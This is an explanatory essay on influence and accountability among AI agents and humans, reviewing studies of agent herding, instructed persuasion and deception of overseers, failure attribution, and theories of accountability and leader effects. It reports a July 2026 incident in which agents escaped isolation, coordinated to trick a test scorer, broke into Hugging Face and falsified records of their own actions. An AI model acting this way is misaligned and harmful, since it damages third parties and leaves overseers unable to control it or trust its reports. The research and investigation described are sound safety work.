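Most scores were above 0.5, and they depended more on the judge than on the peer. The standard deviation of the models' average scores was 0.19 when they acted as judges and 0.10 when they acted as peers. On the sarcasm task, Gemma 3 27B had an average score of 0.89 as a judge, although its labels were almost always consistent when alone. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, whose labels were much less consistent when alone, scored only 0.28. In pairs of different-sized models from the same family, the larger had no consistent advantage.

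Some of the influence came from the explanations. Laustsen and colleagues swapped the labels and explanations of two models, so that each received its own reasoning as if the peer had written it. Llama 70B then moved less (0.43 instead of 0.58), and GPT-OSS moved more (0.39 instead of 0.11). Both gave more weight to GPT-OSS's reasoning, whichever agent appeared to have written it.

Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. Qwen 72B scored 0.13 as a judge with Llama 70B as its peer, but 0.76 when the prompt left out its own earlier answer. Editing a prompt may therefore change how models rank by influence.

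No model type had most of the influence across these pairs. GPT-OSS came closest, because it combined strong persuasion with resistance to others. However, each judge heard from only one peer, once, so the study doesn't show whether such an agent would dominate a larger group over time.

### When the first agents to act have the most influence

Agents can also gain influence because they happen to act first. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji et al., 2026) adapts Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs and some participants could see how often others had downloaded each one. In the new version, AI agents took turns. Each agent looked at the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

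For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 separate "worlds".

- One world of 1,440 agents saw no information about others' choices. It served as the independent baseline.
- Eight worlds of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, with the titles in random order.
- Another eight worlds of 720 agents saw the same counts, with the most recommended songs at the top.

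This made 168,480 agents in all. Every world used a single model, so no model could dominate another.

Worlds with the same model and the same songs ended up with different hits. In unsorted worlds, the songs' shares of recommendations diverged from the independent baseline about nine times as much, on average, as they had for people in the original experiment. In sorted worlds, they diverged about four times as much as for people.

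The choices of the first 30 agents, about 4 percent of each world, often predicted the later agents' choices better than the songs' popularity in the independent world did. This was true for 12 of the 13 models with unsorted lists and for all 13 with sorted lists. Among people, early choices were the better predictor only with sorted lists.

People also corrected herding more reliably than the AI agents did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, choices matched the independent ranking more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the AI agents, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and with sorted lists the average change was close to zero. Models that reason at length before answering generally herded less, but they didn't reliably correct herding when it occurred.

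The comparison with people is rough, since the people listened to and downloaded a different set of songs, while the agents read lyrics. The comparison between worlds is much stronger. All the worlds for a given model and list type started under the same conditions, so the large differences between them must have grown from chance differences in earlier choices.

Early movers therefore had much of the influence as a group, but no single agent did, because each could add at most four recommendations. Measuring one early agent's influence would require changing its choices and rerunning the world. Going first was an advantage here because nobody could withdraw a recommendation, whereas the last agent to act had the advantage with the dam switches because it could undo earlier moves.

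### Persuasion, deception and threats

None of the agents in the cascades was trying to influence the others. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed one agent to steer another by persuasion, deception or coercion. In three of their five settings, a proposer asked an overseer to approve something the overseer had reason to reject, such as code with a security flaw. In a fourth, two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. They compared these runs with baseline runs in which the agent had no instruction to exert undue influence, and collected more than 52,000 usable transcripts from the four settings.

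| Instruction | Rise in approval, all runs (points) | Rise in approval, runs that followed the instruction (points) | Meetings at the preferred time | Negotiations with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 | 17.7 | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 31.2 | 35.5 | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 15.0 | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Without such an instruction, the agent got its preferred meeting time in only 2.7 percent of negotiations. The increases in approval are harder to interpret. The baseline runs stopped at the overseer's first decision, while the instructed proposer could keep trying after a rejection, so some of each increase may come from the extra attempts. This affects all three instructions, so the ranking of deception above the others is more reliable than the size of any one effect.

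The agents also didn't stick to their assigned technique. In the approval settings, 57 percent of the persuasion transcripts contained a false claim, although the instructions forbade fabrication. Agents nearly always combined threats with arguments, and no overseer gave a threat as its reason for approving.

In the fifth setting, two AI agents researched the same problem and shared a forum. Giving one agent a hidden aim of diverting the other raised the rate at which the other changed direction by an average of 21 percentage points. The rate rose by more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was paired with a copy of itself, while several other models had little effect.

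Smith and colleagues chose in advance which agent would try to exert influence, so their experiment can't show where influence would concentrate on its own. They found no consistent ranking of the models as persuaders in the approval settings. The experiment does show that formal authority is a poor guide to influence, as when an official follows an adviser. The proposers still fell well short of decisive control, since the overseer approved only 43 percent of the time even when a proposer instructed to deceive made a false claim.

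### Tracing a failure to an agent

After a failure, investigators usually want to know who caused that one outcome, and they may have only a log. One approach is to have a language model read the log and name the agent at fault. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that on the Who&When benchmark, which tests failure attribution in groups of agents, the best methods of this kind identified the right agent only 53.5 percent of the time and the step where things went wrong 14.2 percent of the time. Such methods also assume that one agent is at fault and that the log is accurate.

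Du and Chen's system, Audita, drops both assumptions. Each agent signs its messages cryptographically and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. The system seals these into a record that nobody can alter undetected. After a failure, it discards any message whose intended effect never reached the outcome, such as an order to open the gate that arrived after somebody had already opened it.

The system then looks for the smallest set of remaining messages, X, whose alteration would have prevented the failure, perhaps while holding another set of messages, W, as they were. Each message in X gets a score of

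ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

where the bars mean the number of messages in a set. An agent's score is the highest that any of its messages receives. This matches Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, so if all three members of the majority board voted to open the gate and the valley flooded, each would score 1/2. Before reporting a cause, the system reruns the events without it to check that the failure becomes less likely.

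The method can also score omissions, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt, and it marks agents that only passed on what they received. Each message can be traced to whoever holds the signing key, who may be a human supervisor, but the key can't be used to identify anyone who gave that person instructions over the telephone.

Du and Chen report that Audita had about a third of the attribution error of a standard language-model judge when groups of agents solved school mathematics problems. On their own benchmark of robot accidents, it recovered the planted responsibility exactly and blamed nobody for genuine accidents. These results apply to tests in which researchers have built in the right answer. Audita's guarantees also hold only if investigators can rerun the agents exactly, all influence passes through the recorded messages and nobody steals a key.

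A causal test can correctly find that one agent's message led to harm even when another agent is to blame. Du and Chen describe an insider that follows the rule "if the victim sends its usual message, issue a harmful command and cite the message; otherwise behave". Removing the victim's message would have prevented the harm, so the victim gets a causal score of 1. Under Audita, an agent is therefore culpable only if it also broke a duty registered in advance. A tester who silenced one agent at a time would face the same problem, and would need to examine the insider's rule as well as the victim's message.

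### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to post messages where others could read them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and most were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

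The main message board began with one agent's request for help. About ten hours later, that agent handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10 percent of all those on the board while it was active, and many of the agents that received them passed work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that led back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be between 17 and 48 percent.

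The successor was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. Another agent found the first way in and shared it, and others then took charge of dividing up the work. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined quickly. Direct orders seem to explain only some of this. An AI system classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It listed an assignment or a division of labour as a motive for 25 of them, and an interest in the scorer for 97. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications in detail.

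Influence was therefore somewhat concentrated in a few coordinators, but different projects had different ones. Other agents could also block particular actions. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea, and the first agent dropped it.

Counting each agent's entries on the board would have been a poor way to measure its influence. More than a million of the roughly 1.2 million entries were fragments of 5,855 files, or about 180 entries per file. An agent could have posted the most entries by uploading a few large files, without changing what any other agent did.

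Establishing whether any one agent was necessary is much harder. Some agents had set up a board hours before the main one, and the founder of the main board didn't know about it. Two agents also appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently. If the founder had never posted, another agent might well have started a similar board, but only reruns could show how likely that was. The investigators had no access to the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't use it either.

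That 95 percent figure does not show that the internal model was unusually influential. Judging that would require comparing the figure with the model's share of all the agents OpenAI started. The investigators' transcripts also came only from agents that had used the board or showed signs of joining the intrusion, so there was no comparison group of agents that had never seen the board.

Early on July 12, many agents stopped running at the same time, including every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified, and activity fell sharply. This resembled the natural experiments in which economists use the sudden deaths of leaders to estimate how much those leaders mattered. But many followers stopped along with the coordinators, and the attack had turned up little about the scorer, so either of these facts could also explain the decline.

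The records were also unreliable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, agents had falsified the record of their own actions, for example by making one command appear in place of another. The falsifications investigators found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. They also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, which makes it harder to tell which agent acted first. To get through the volume of text, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them.

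Names on the board did not prove identity either, because any agent could post under any name. One agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action nobody had intended. At least 19 agents then began to sign their messages, but they had signed only 429 messages by the end of July 13. Signing every message would have made it easier to tell who gave which order, but it would not have met Audita's other requirements, because the investigators couldn't rerun the main model and some agents also exchanged files outside the board.

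## What accountability requires of a controlling agent

Identifying the agent with the most influence achieves little unless somebody can hold that agent accountable for what it does. Accountability requires that other people can affect something the agent cares about and that the agent cannot stop them, so it also limits the agent's power.

### The parts of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The word comes from bookkeeping, and Bovens traces it to 1085, when William I of England required property holders to report what they owned. In that case the sovereign held his subjects to account, but the word now usually refers to subjects holding those in power to account.

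The forum can be a person, such as a manager or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or a parliament, and it need not have appointed the actor. The consequences can be fines, dismissal, rewards or damaging publicity. They can come from somebody other than the forum, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Bovens argues that accountability requires possible consequences, because an actor who risks nothing is only providing information, though some writers think reporting and debate are enough. The consequences need not actually occur, so an official whose forum always approves of her is still accountable.

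Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, add that both sides must recognise the standards and the forum's authority to apply them. A state that doesn't invade its neighbour because it fears the neighbour's army is constrained by the neighbour but not accountable to it.

People can agree that an agent should be accountable and disagree about who the forum should be. On one model, power-holders answer to those who gave them the power, and on another, to those affected by their decisions. World Bank officials can say they answer to their supervisors and ultimately to member states, while critics reply that they don't answer to the poor people whose lives the Bank's policies change. B and C could have the same dispute with the farmers downstream if they appoint A to run the dam.

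A can also be held to different standards. If she is an instrument of B and C, she fails whenever she departs from their wishes. If she is a trustee, as a judge is, she may defy them as long as she stays within her powers and serves the purposes of her office. The standard affects who has influence over the gate, because an A who always does what B and C want only relays their influence, even though nobody else can give the order.

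Sometimes nobody has settled who the forum is. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's video and logs could serve as its account of what happened, but the forum might be Uber, the safety driver or a regulator, and each would apply different standards. Uber might care most about its reputation, while a regulator would care about road safety.

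### Transparency, responsiveness, liability and good character

Transparency helps a forum but doesn't create one. If A publishes her orders every night and nobody has the job of reading them, she is transparent without being accountable. She could also be accountable without publishing anything, by explaining herself to B and C in private.

Responsiveness concerns what an agent does before it decides. A might consult every farmer in the valley and follow their advice, yet owe nobody an explanation if the valley floods. Bovens criticises the European Commission for blurring this distinction when it proposed to improve accountability through wider consultation.

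Liability is a duty to compensate people for harm, which is different from accountability. A court can impose liability without asking whether the defendant's reasons were good, and a forum can hold an official accountable by dismissing them even if they owe nobody any money. The payments might barely affect a very rich agent, even one that is fully liable.

A selfish A who behaves well only because she fears dismissal is accountable. A conscientious A with a job for life is not, although American writers in particular often use "accountable" as praise for officials who behave well.

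### Consequences the controller cannot block

The proof that at most one agent has decisive control of an outcome also limits who can be accountable. Suppose the outcome is whether A is kept in her position or removed. If A can guarantee that she is kept whatever the others do, they can't remove her, even by acting together, as long as she uses that power.

The same reasoning applies to A's pay, her freedom and anything else she cares about. If she can secure all of these no matter what the others do, no forum can impose a consequence on her. She may still choose to explain herself, but she can stop whenever she likes. An agent with decisive control over everything, including its own removal, therefore can't be accountable.

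A does not need decisive control of her tenure to escape dismissal. The power to keep herself in office is enough, even if she could not resign. The forum does not need the power to guarantee her removal, either. If a critical report raises the chance of her dismissal from 1 to 30 percent, its writers have influence over her tenure that she can't block.

One objection is that even an absolute ruler may want sincere admiration, which nobody can command. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, so such a ruler could be slightly accountable. The argument still holds, because it concerns an agent with decisive control over everything she cares about, and this ruler lacks that control. In practice the consequence may be weak, because the ruler can often stop critics from publishing.

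An agent can have sole control of one outcome and still be accountable. Suppose A alone decides the gate's position each evening, and every morning she must explain her decision to B and C, who can question her and can dismiss her if both vote to. This arrangement meets every part of Bovens's definition. A still has decisive control of the gate tonight, but not over the whole season, because B and C can replace her.

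If B and C can dismiss A after she gives her order but before the gate moves, they can block the order, and she no longer has decisive control even for one night. Grant and Keohane would classify this power as a check or balance, because accountability in their sense always operates after the fact. They contrast the American president's veto, which is a check, with impeachment, which is an accountability mechanism. Bovens, however, counts a forum's veto as one of the consequences an actor may face. Accountability can therefore limit the controller's ability to act under Bovens's definition but not under Grant and Keohane's narrower one, although the fear of later punishment can still change what she does.

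Control of the gate can also help A keep her job. Dismissing her takes both B's and C's votes, so she needs to win over only one of them, which she could do by threatening to flood B's farm or promising C extra water. If either could dismiss her alone, she would have to satisfy both. But each could then gain more influence over the gate by threatening to dismiss her unless she moved it as they wished.

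A simple calculation shows how strong the threat of dismissal is. Suppose that A's job is worth w to her each night, she values each night at δ times the one before, and misusing the gate once would gain her g. If B and C detect the misuse and dismiss her with probability p, she does better to behave when

g ≤ pδw / (1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the value of the future nights A would lose, multiplied by the chance of losing them. With δ = 0.9 and certain detection, the threat deters any misuse worth up to nine nights in the job. If B and C catch only half of all misuse, the limit falls to four and a half nights. The threat deters nothing on a night that A knows will be her last.

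### Who guards the guardians

B and C must also be willing to dismiss A. If A bribes them, someone else may have to hold them to account, and then someone must watch that person. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who asked in his 2007 Nobel lecture who will guard the guardians, treated enforcers as players with choices of their own. A rule to dismiss A if she misuses the gate has no effect unless B and C would choose to follow it.

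In a chain of guardians, nobody guards the last one. Arranging the guardians in a ring solves this problem without requiring a perfectly trustworthy guardian, but only if they don't collude. Suppose that B can dismiss A, C can dismiss B, and A can dismiss C, so nobody controls her own tenure. If A and B cooperate, A can dismiss C, the only one who can dismiss B, and B can leave A in place.

A controlling agent might try to solve the problem by promising to accept limits. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu explained why such promises often fail. Citizens and a ruler could both gain if the citizens paid the ruler to stop a wasteful policy, but no court could make the ruler keep the promise after they paid. If the ruler gave up power first, the citizens could stop paying. Similarly, A's promise to leave if B and C vote against her does not bind her while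 she can still guarantee that she stays.

Repeated elections offer a partial reply, because a ruler who expects to win future elections may find it worth keeping a promise that nobody can enforce. As in the calculation above, she has future terms in office to lose. This assumes that losing an election removes the ruler. Most rulers depend on soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and a public result can help these people refuse together, since each knows that the others have seen it. A ruler who depends on them never had decisive control of her own tenure. The reply fails for an agent that doesn't need anybody's cooperation.

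### Why one controller is easier to blame

Concentrated control can also make accountability easier because a forum has to know whom to judge. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788) that the United States should have a single president, partly because several executives could blame each other and leave the public unable to tell who was at fault. Kacianka and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's view that responsibility cannot "be divided without being weakened". Grant and Keohane likewise see an advantage in delegating a particular power to an official, because people then know whom to blame.

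The political scientists G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten made this idea testable in 1993 and called it "clarity of responsibility". They expected voters to punish governments for a bad economy more consistently when one party was clearly in charge than when power was split among coalition partners or opposing chambers.

Mill's claim is only partly true of the degree of responsibility that Chockler and Halpern define.

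| Decision | Degree of responsibility of each person in favour | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|
| A decides alone | 1 | 1 |
| 6–5 vote | 1 | 6 |
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| 1001–0 vote | 1/501 | 2.00 |

In the 6–5 vote, six people share the decision and each is as responsible as a sole controller would be. Each person's responsibility falls when the majority is larger than necessary. If a forum fined people 600 pounds times their degree of responsibility, each of the six would pay 600 pounds, but after an 11–0 vote each voter would pay only 100. Someone who wanted a risky proposal to pass would then have a reason to recruit more supporters than the proposal needed. A forum that punished only people whose vote was decisive would punish nobody after the 11–0 vote.

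Secret ballots also make it harder to assign responsibility. If the forum knows that the vote was 6–5 but not who voted which way, and has no other information, each member has a 6/11 chance of being fully responsible. Punishing all eleven would punish five people who voted against the proposal. An 11–0 vote reveals everyone's choice even when the ballot is secret, but each person's responsibility is lowest in such a vote.

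The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome for which no individual is morally responsible. A void can occur even if everyone has the highest degree of causal responsibility. Suppose the board must open the gate if a majority answers yes to each of three questions: whether the river is dangerously high, whether the valley is clear, and whether the gate is sound. A answers no only to the first question, B only to the second and C only to the third. Each question passes 2–1 and the gate opens, although all three members think it should stay shut. (Philip Pettit has discussed a workplace vote with this structure.)

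Every yes vote was critical, so each member has a degree of responsibility of 1. But if they all answered honestly and had good evidence, it is hard to say which of them did wrong. A sole controller couldn't claim that the procedure opened the gate against her judgement, though she could still claim that a faulty gauge misled her.

The same lack of clarity can affect the forum. If A floods the valley and B and C both vote to keep her, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for her staying, because either vote would be decisive only if the other changed. *Quantified Degrees of Group Responsibility* (Yazdanpanah and Dastani, 2018) proposes a measure that applies before anyone acts, based on the power to prevent an outcome. It also gives B and C 1/2 each, since each is half of the pair that can dismiss A.

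Clarity and consequences therefore don't have to conflict. One agent can have sole control of the gate, which makes it clear who is responsible for it, while somebody else decides whether that agent stays in office. The two conflict when controlling the gate also lets the agent keep itself in office.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that accountability can become impossible when humans and sufficiently autonomous AI systems act together. They represent accountability as a way of dividing responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which must satisfy four axioms:

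- Attributability: an agent has a share only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
- Foreseeability: an agent's share cannot exceed the outcome's probability, given the agent's action and what it knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share reaches some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes humans and AI systems. In a hospital example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a physician, who sends updates back to the diagnostic model. Each AI system's autonomy is the product of two fractions: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest autonomy among the AI systems in these loops.

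The proof has three steps. Some outcomes depend only on the agents in the smallest loop, so by attributability nobody outside it can have a share. A lemma then says that no agent in the loop can give such an outcome a probability above 1 − Λ, because each must predict an AI system whose reasoning is partly hidden. If the loop has n agents, foreseeability limits their combined share to n(1 − Λ), which is less than the required total of 1 whenever

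Λ > 1 − 1/n.

This threshold is 1/2 for a loop of two agents, 2/3 for three and 9/10 for ten. With three agents and Λ = 0.7, the shares add up to at most 0.9, leaving at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits and oversight boards can't close the gap unless they reduce the AI systems' autonomy.

However, the axioms conflict even without AI. Suppose A works alone, opens the gate knowing this has a 30 percent chance of flooding the valley, and the valley floods. Foreseeability limits her share to 0.3, but completeness requires it to be 1. The paper's proof that acceptable divisions exist below the threshold assumes that the agents' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is false here. The foreseeability axiom treats a low probability as poor foresight, although A may have known the risk exactly.

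The lemma also fails for outcomes with only two values. Suppose a human and an AI system in a loop decide whether the gate opens, and Λ is 0.8. The lemma implies that neither can give "open" a probability above 0.2. The same limit applies to "shut", because anybody who can't affect whether the gate opens can't affect whether it stays shut. But the two probabilities must add up to 1. The bound in the paper's appendix includes how likely the outcome was to begin with, but the lemma leaves this out.

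Even if the proof could be repaired, the theorem would have little bearing on existing groups. Λ is 0.175 in the hospital example and 0.621 in a financial trading example, both below the threshold of 0.667. A third example, of AI systems that assist elected officials, has no loop. The trading group crosses the threshold only when Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its autonomy. They chose these values themselves, and say that their simulations of 3,000 artificial groups test only whether the model is internally consistent. Nobody has yet estimated Λ for a deployed group.

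Another weakness is that Λ reflects only the least autonomous AI system in the loops. If a loop gained one AI system that always obeys its supervisor, Λ would fall to 0 and the whole group would be governable by the paper's account, however independently the other systems behaved.

Accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't involve shares of responsibility, so completeness is a demanding requirement for it. B and C can require A to explain a flood, and dismiss her if her explanation is poor, without calculating her share of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that courts can also hold each of several defendants fully liable for the same harm, and they suggest that responsibility above the threshold could belong to coalitions instead of individuals. The paper identifies a real difficulty, that people in a loop may be unable to predict what their AI systems will do, but it doesn't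 prove that this makes accountability impossible.

### How people assign causality between humans and AI

A forum of ordinary people might not use any formal measure of responsibility. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with online participants from Britain and the United States. Participants read a story in which a person used an AI system that hacked bank accounts, then rated each agent's causal role and blame from 0 to 100. The second experiment varied who chose the goal and who chose the means, which was hacking. The goal was to make money when the person chose it and to gain power when the AI system did.

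| Who chose what | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI the means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants gave higher causality ratings to whoever decided on the hacking. When the user chose both the goal and the means, participants thought the theft would have been about equally unlikely without the user or without the AI system. They still rated the user as more causal, so their ratings reflected more than whose absence would have prevented the harm. The AI system's causality rating did not change significantly when it chose the goal as well as the means.

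Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI system told a person to hack the accounts and the person did it, participants gave the person about 84 for causality and the AI system 56. The person therefore received the higher rating both when giving the order and when carrying it out. When the AI system asked only for money and the person chose to hack, the person received about 93 and the AI system 27.

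Adding other parties to the story also changed the ratings. When the story mentioned a developer who had skipped security tests, the user's ratings fell but the AI system's hardly changed. When it split the AI system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's causality rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had given the same innocuous instruction. Participants could rate every agent highly, so they did not have to lower one agent's rating to raise another's. A forum might therefore blame the user less only because a report describes the technology in more detail.

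Some of the differences between the experiments may come from the samples, because the later experiments recruited new participants, who were on average seven to nine years older than those in the second experiment. The word "cause" is also ambiguous. Kacianka and colleagues describe experiments in which two gardeners had instructions about which fertilizer to use and a plant died. Most participants named the gardener who broke the instructions as the cause, not the fertilizer, which suggests they understood the question as partly about fault.

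People also hold an agent more responsible if it can influence others. Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, in *Responsibility for influencing others*, showed 50 participants how a five-member club voted when some members could see another's vote. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated responsibility at 8.3 for members who knew that others could see their vote, 7.9 for members who didn't know, and 7.6 for members who voted independently. In another experiment, with 50 new participants, the ratings were 8.3 for mentors who had advised other voters and 7.3 for independent voters. A mentor whose advice nobody followed still received 7.9. The participants seem to have judged mentors partly by the influence they could have had.

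Hu and colleagues' participants held members of a large majority almost as responsible as members of a narrow one. In the first experiment, each extra vote lowered the responsibility ratings by only 0.07 points out of 10. By contrast, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility for independent votes in a club of five falls from 1 in a 3–2 vote to 1/2 at 4–1 and 1/3 at 5–0. Hu and colleagues asked only about small clubs and harmless proposals.

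## Evidence from leaders, elections, audits and laboratory experiments

To find out how much one powerful person matters, researchers study cases where chance removed that person, such as through a heart attack or a plane crash. They rely on these cases because they can't restart a country with a different ruler, as they can restart a group of AI agents. Other researchers have used lotteries and experiments to test whether powerful people behave differently when they have to answer to somebody.

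### Rulers who died in office

Countries often change leaders because the economy is doing badly, and growth may then recover whoever takes over. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Its data cover 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. It excludes the 28 who were assassinated, because a failing economy might provoke an assassination. It also excludes deaths with too little data or too soon after another leader's death, which leaves 57.

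For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, and left out the year of the death itself. Growth fluctuates for many reasons, so they calculated a ratio, J, of the size of these changes (squared and averaged) to the size that each country's ordinary fluctuations would produce. If leaders made no difference, J should be about 1. It was 1.312. To convert this into an effect on growth, they used

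θ² = (J − 1)σ² / (T(1 − ρ)).

Here θ is the change in annual growth from a leader one standard deviation better, σ is the standard deviation of annual growth (about 6 percentage points), T is the number of years on each side of the death, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year. An economy that grew that much faster for ten years would end up about 16 percent larger than it otherwise would have been.

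The average change in growth after a death was close to zero, because some countries did better afterwards and others did worse. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent a year after him. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died. No single case proves much, but taken together the changes were too large to be ordinary fluctuations. Jones and Olken also repeated the test as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, and found no unusual changes in growth at those dates.

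The effect came from autocracies, where J was 1.621 and θ about 2.1 points. In democracies the deaths had no detectable effect on growth. Among autocracies, the effect was strong in countries without political parties and absent in countries with them, although these groups are small. There was also no effect in the poorest countries. Jones and Olken suggest that a ruler whose state barely functions can do little to affect the economy, so even an unconstrained ruler may have little influence.

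These results measure how much leaders differ from one another, not how much power each has. If A alone decides whether the dam gate opens, and her successor would make the same decision every night, A's death doesn't change when the gate opens, even though she controlled it. The lack of an effect in democracies could therefore mean that parliaments and courts restrain leaders, or that elections keep choosing similar leaders.

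*Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the same two economists, compares countries where an assassination attempt killed the leader with countries where one failed. Once somebody fires at a leader or sets off a bomb, luck largely decides whether the leader dies, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. The study covers 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. After an autocrat's assassination, a country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than after a failed attempt. The assassination of a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions.

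One person's survival can therefore affect what kind of government a country has, as well as how fast its economy grows. But the 13 points are the difference between successful and failed assassination attempts, and the outcomes of both may differ from what would have happened without any attempt. An autocrat who survives a bomb may respond by arresting the opposition, which would widen the gap even if successful assassinations had no effect.

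### Chief executives in hospital

In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) matched Danish hospital records with the accounts of 12,753 companies from 1996 to 2012. They compared each company's performance when its chief executive was in hospital with its performance at other times. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8 percent of its average level. This is a large effect for ten days, but people stay away from work long after they leave hospital. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who had no hospital stay.

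Poor company performance could also cause illness, or executives might schedule surgery for quiet periods. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only illnesses that medical research doesn't link to stress, and then with only the deadliest diseases, for which nobody would delay treatment. The findings were similar. When another senior manager went to hospital, the effect was about half as large.

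The effects were large in family firms and in firms without a board, where power is more concentrated. This resembles the finding about autocrats without parties. However, a chief executive in a family firm may also do more of the daily work herself, so her absence might hurt the firm even if she had no unusual authority over others.

### Luck that looks like leadership

An economy may boom for several years for reasons unrelated to its government, and whoever is in office will look talented. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a test of whether leaders matter that allows for such runs of luck.

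Researchers first measure how well who was in office, and when, accounts for variation in an outcome such as growth. Then they shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, keeping the length of each leader's term the same, and measure the fit again. Repeating this many times shows how good a fit chance alone would produce. If the true order fits better than almost all the shuffled ones, the leaders probably made a difference.

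When Berry and Fowler randomly reassigned the terms of American mayors, the shuffled terms still seemed to explain 61 percent of the variation in employment. The real terms explained the same share, so that figure is not evidence that mayors affect employment.

| Leaders | Outcome | Probability of so good a fit by chance | Estimated share of variation due to leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, all countries | Economic growth | 0.003 | 24% |
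| National leaders, countries that were always autocracies | Economic growth | 0.053 | 23% |
| National leaders, countries that changed regime | Economic growth | 0.006 | 26% |
| National leaders, countries that were always democracies | Economic growth | 0.506 | 0% |
| American state governors | Income per person | 0.239 | 16% |
| American state governors | Property crime | 0.038 | 18% |
| American mayors | Employment | 0.429 | 7% |
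| Chief executives of large American companies | Return on assets | 0.411 | 0% |
| Professional American football coaches | Games won | 0.015 | 21% |

Berry and Fowler's results for national leaders broadly support Jones and Olken, but they also show strong effects in countries that moved between autocracy and democracy. Berry and Fowler tested each group of countries separately. Finding a clear effect in one group but not in another is weaker evidence that the groups differ than a direct comparison would be.

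Berry and Fowler estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 points to annual growth, nearly the same as Jones and Olken's figure. But they appear to have reached this estimate by multiplying the standard deviation of growth, 6 points, by 24 percent, which makes the match less exact. If leaders account for 24 percent of the variance, the standard deviation of their effects is √0.24 × 6, or about 2.9 points. However, Berry and Fowler's percentages seem to compare standard deviations, because in their simulations leader effects one-ninth as large as the random noise make up a tenth of the variation. In that case leaders account for only about 9 percent of the variance, and the standard deviation of their effects is about 1.8 points. Either way, most of the variation in growth has other causes.

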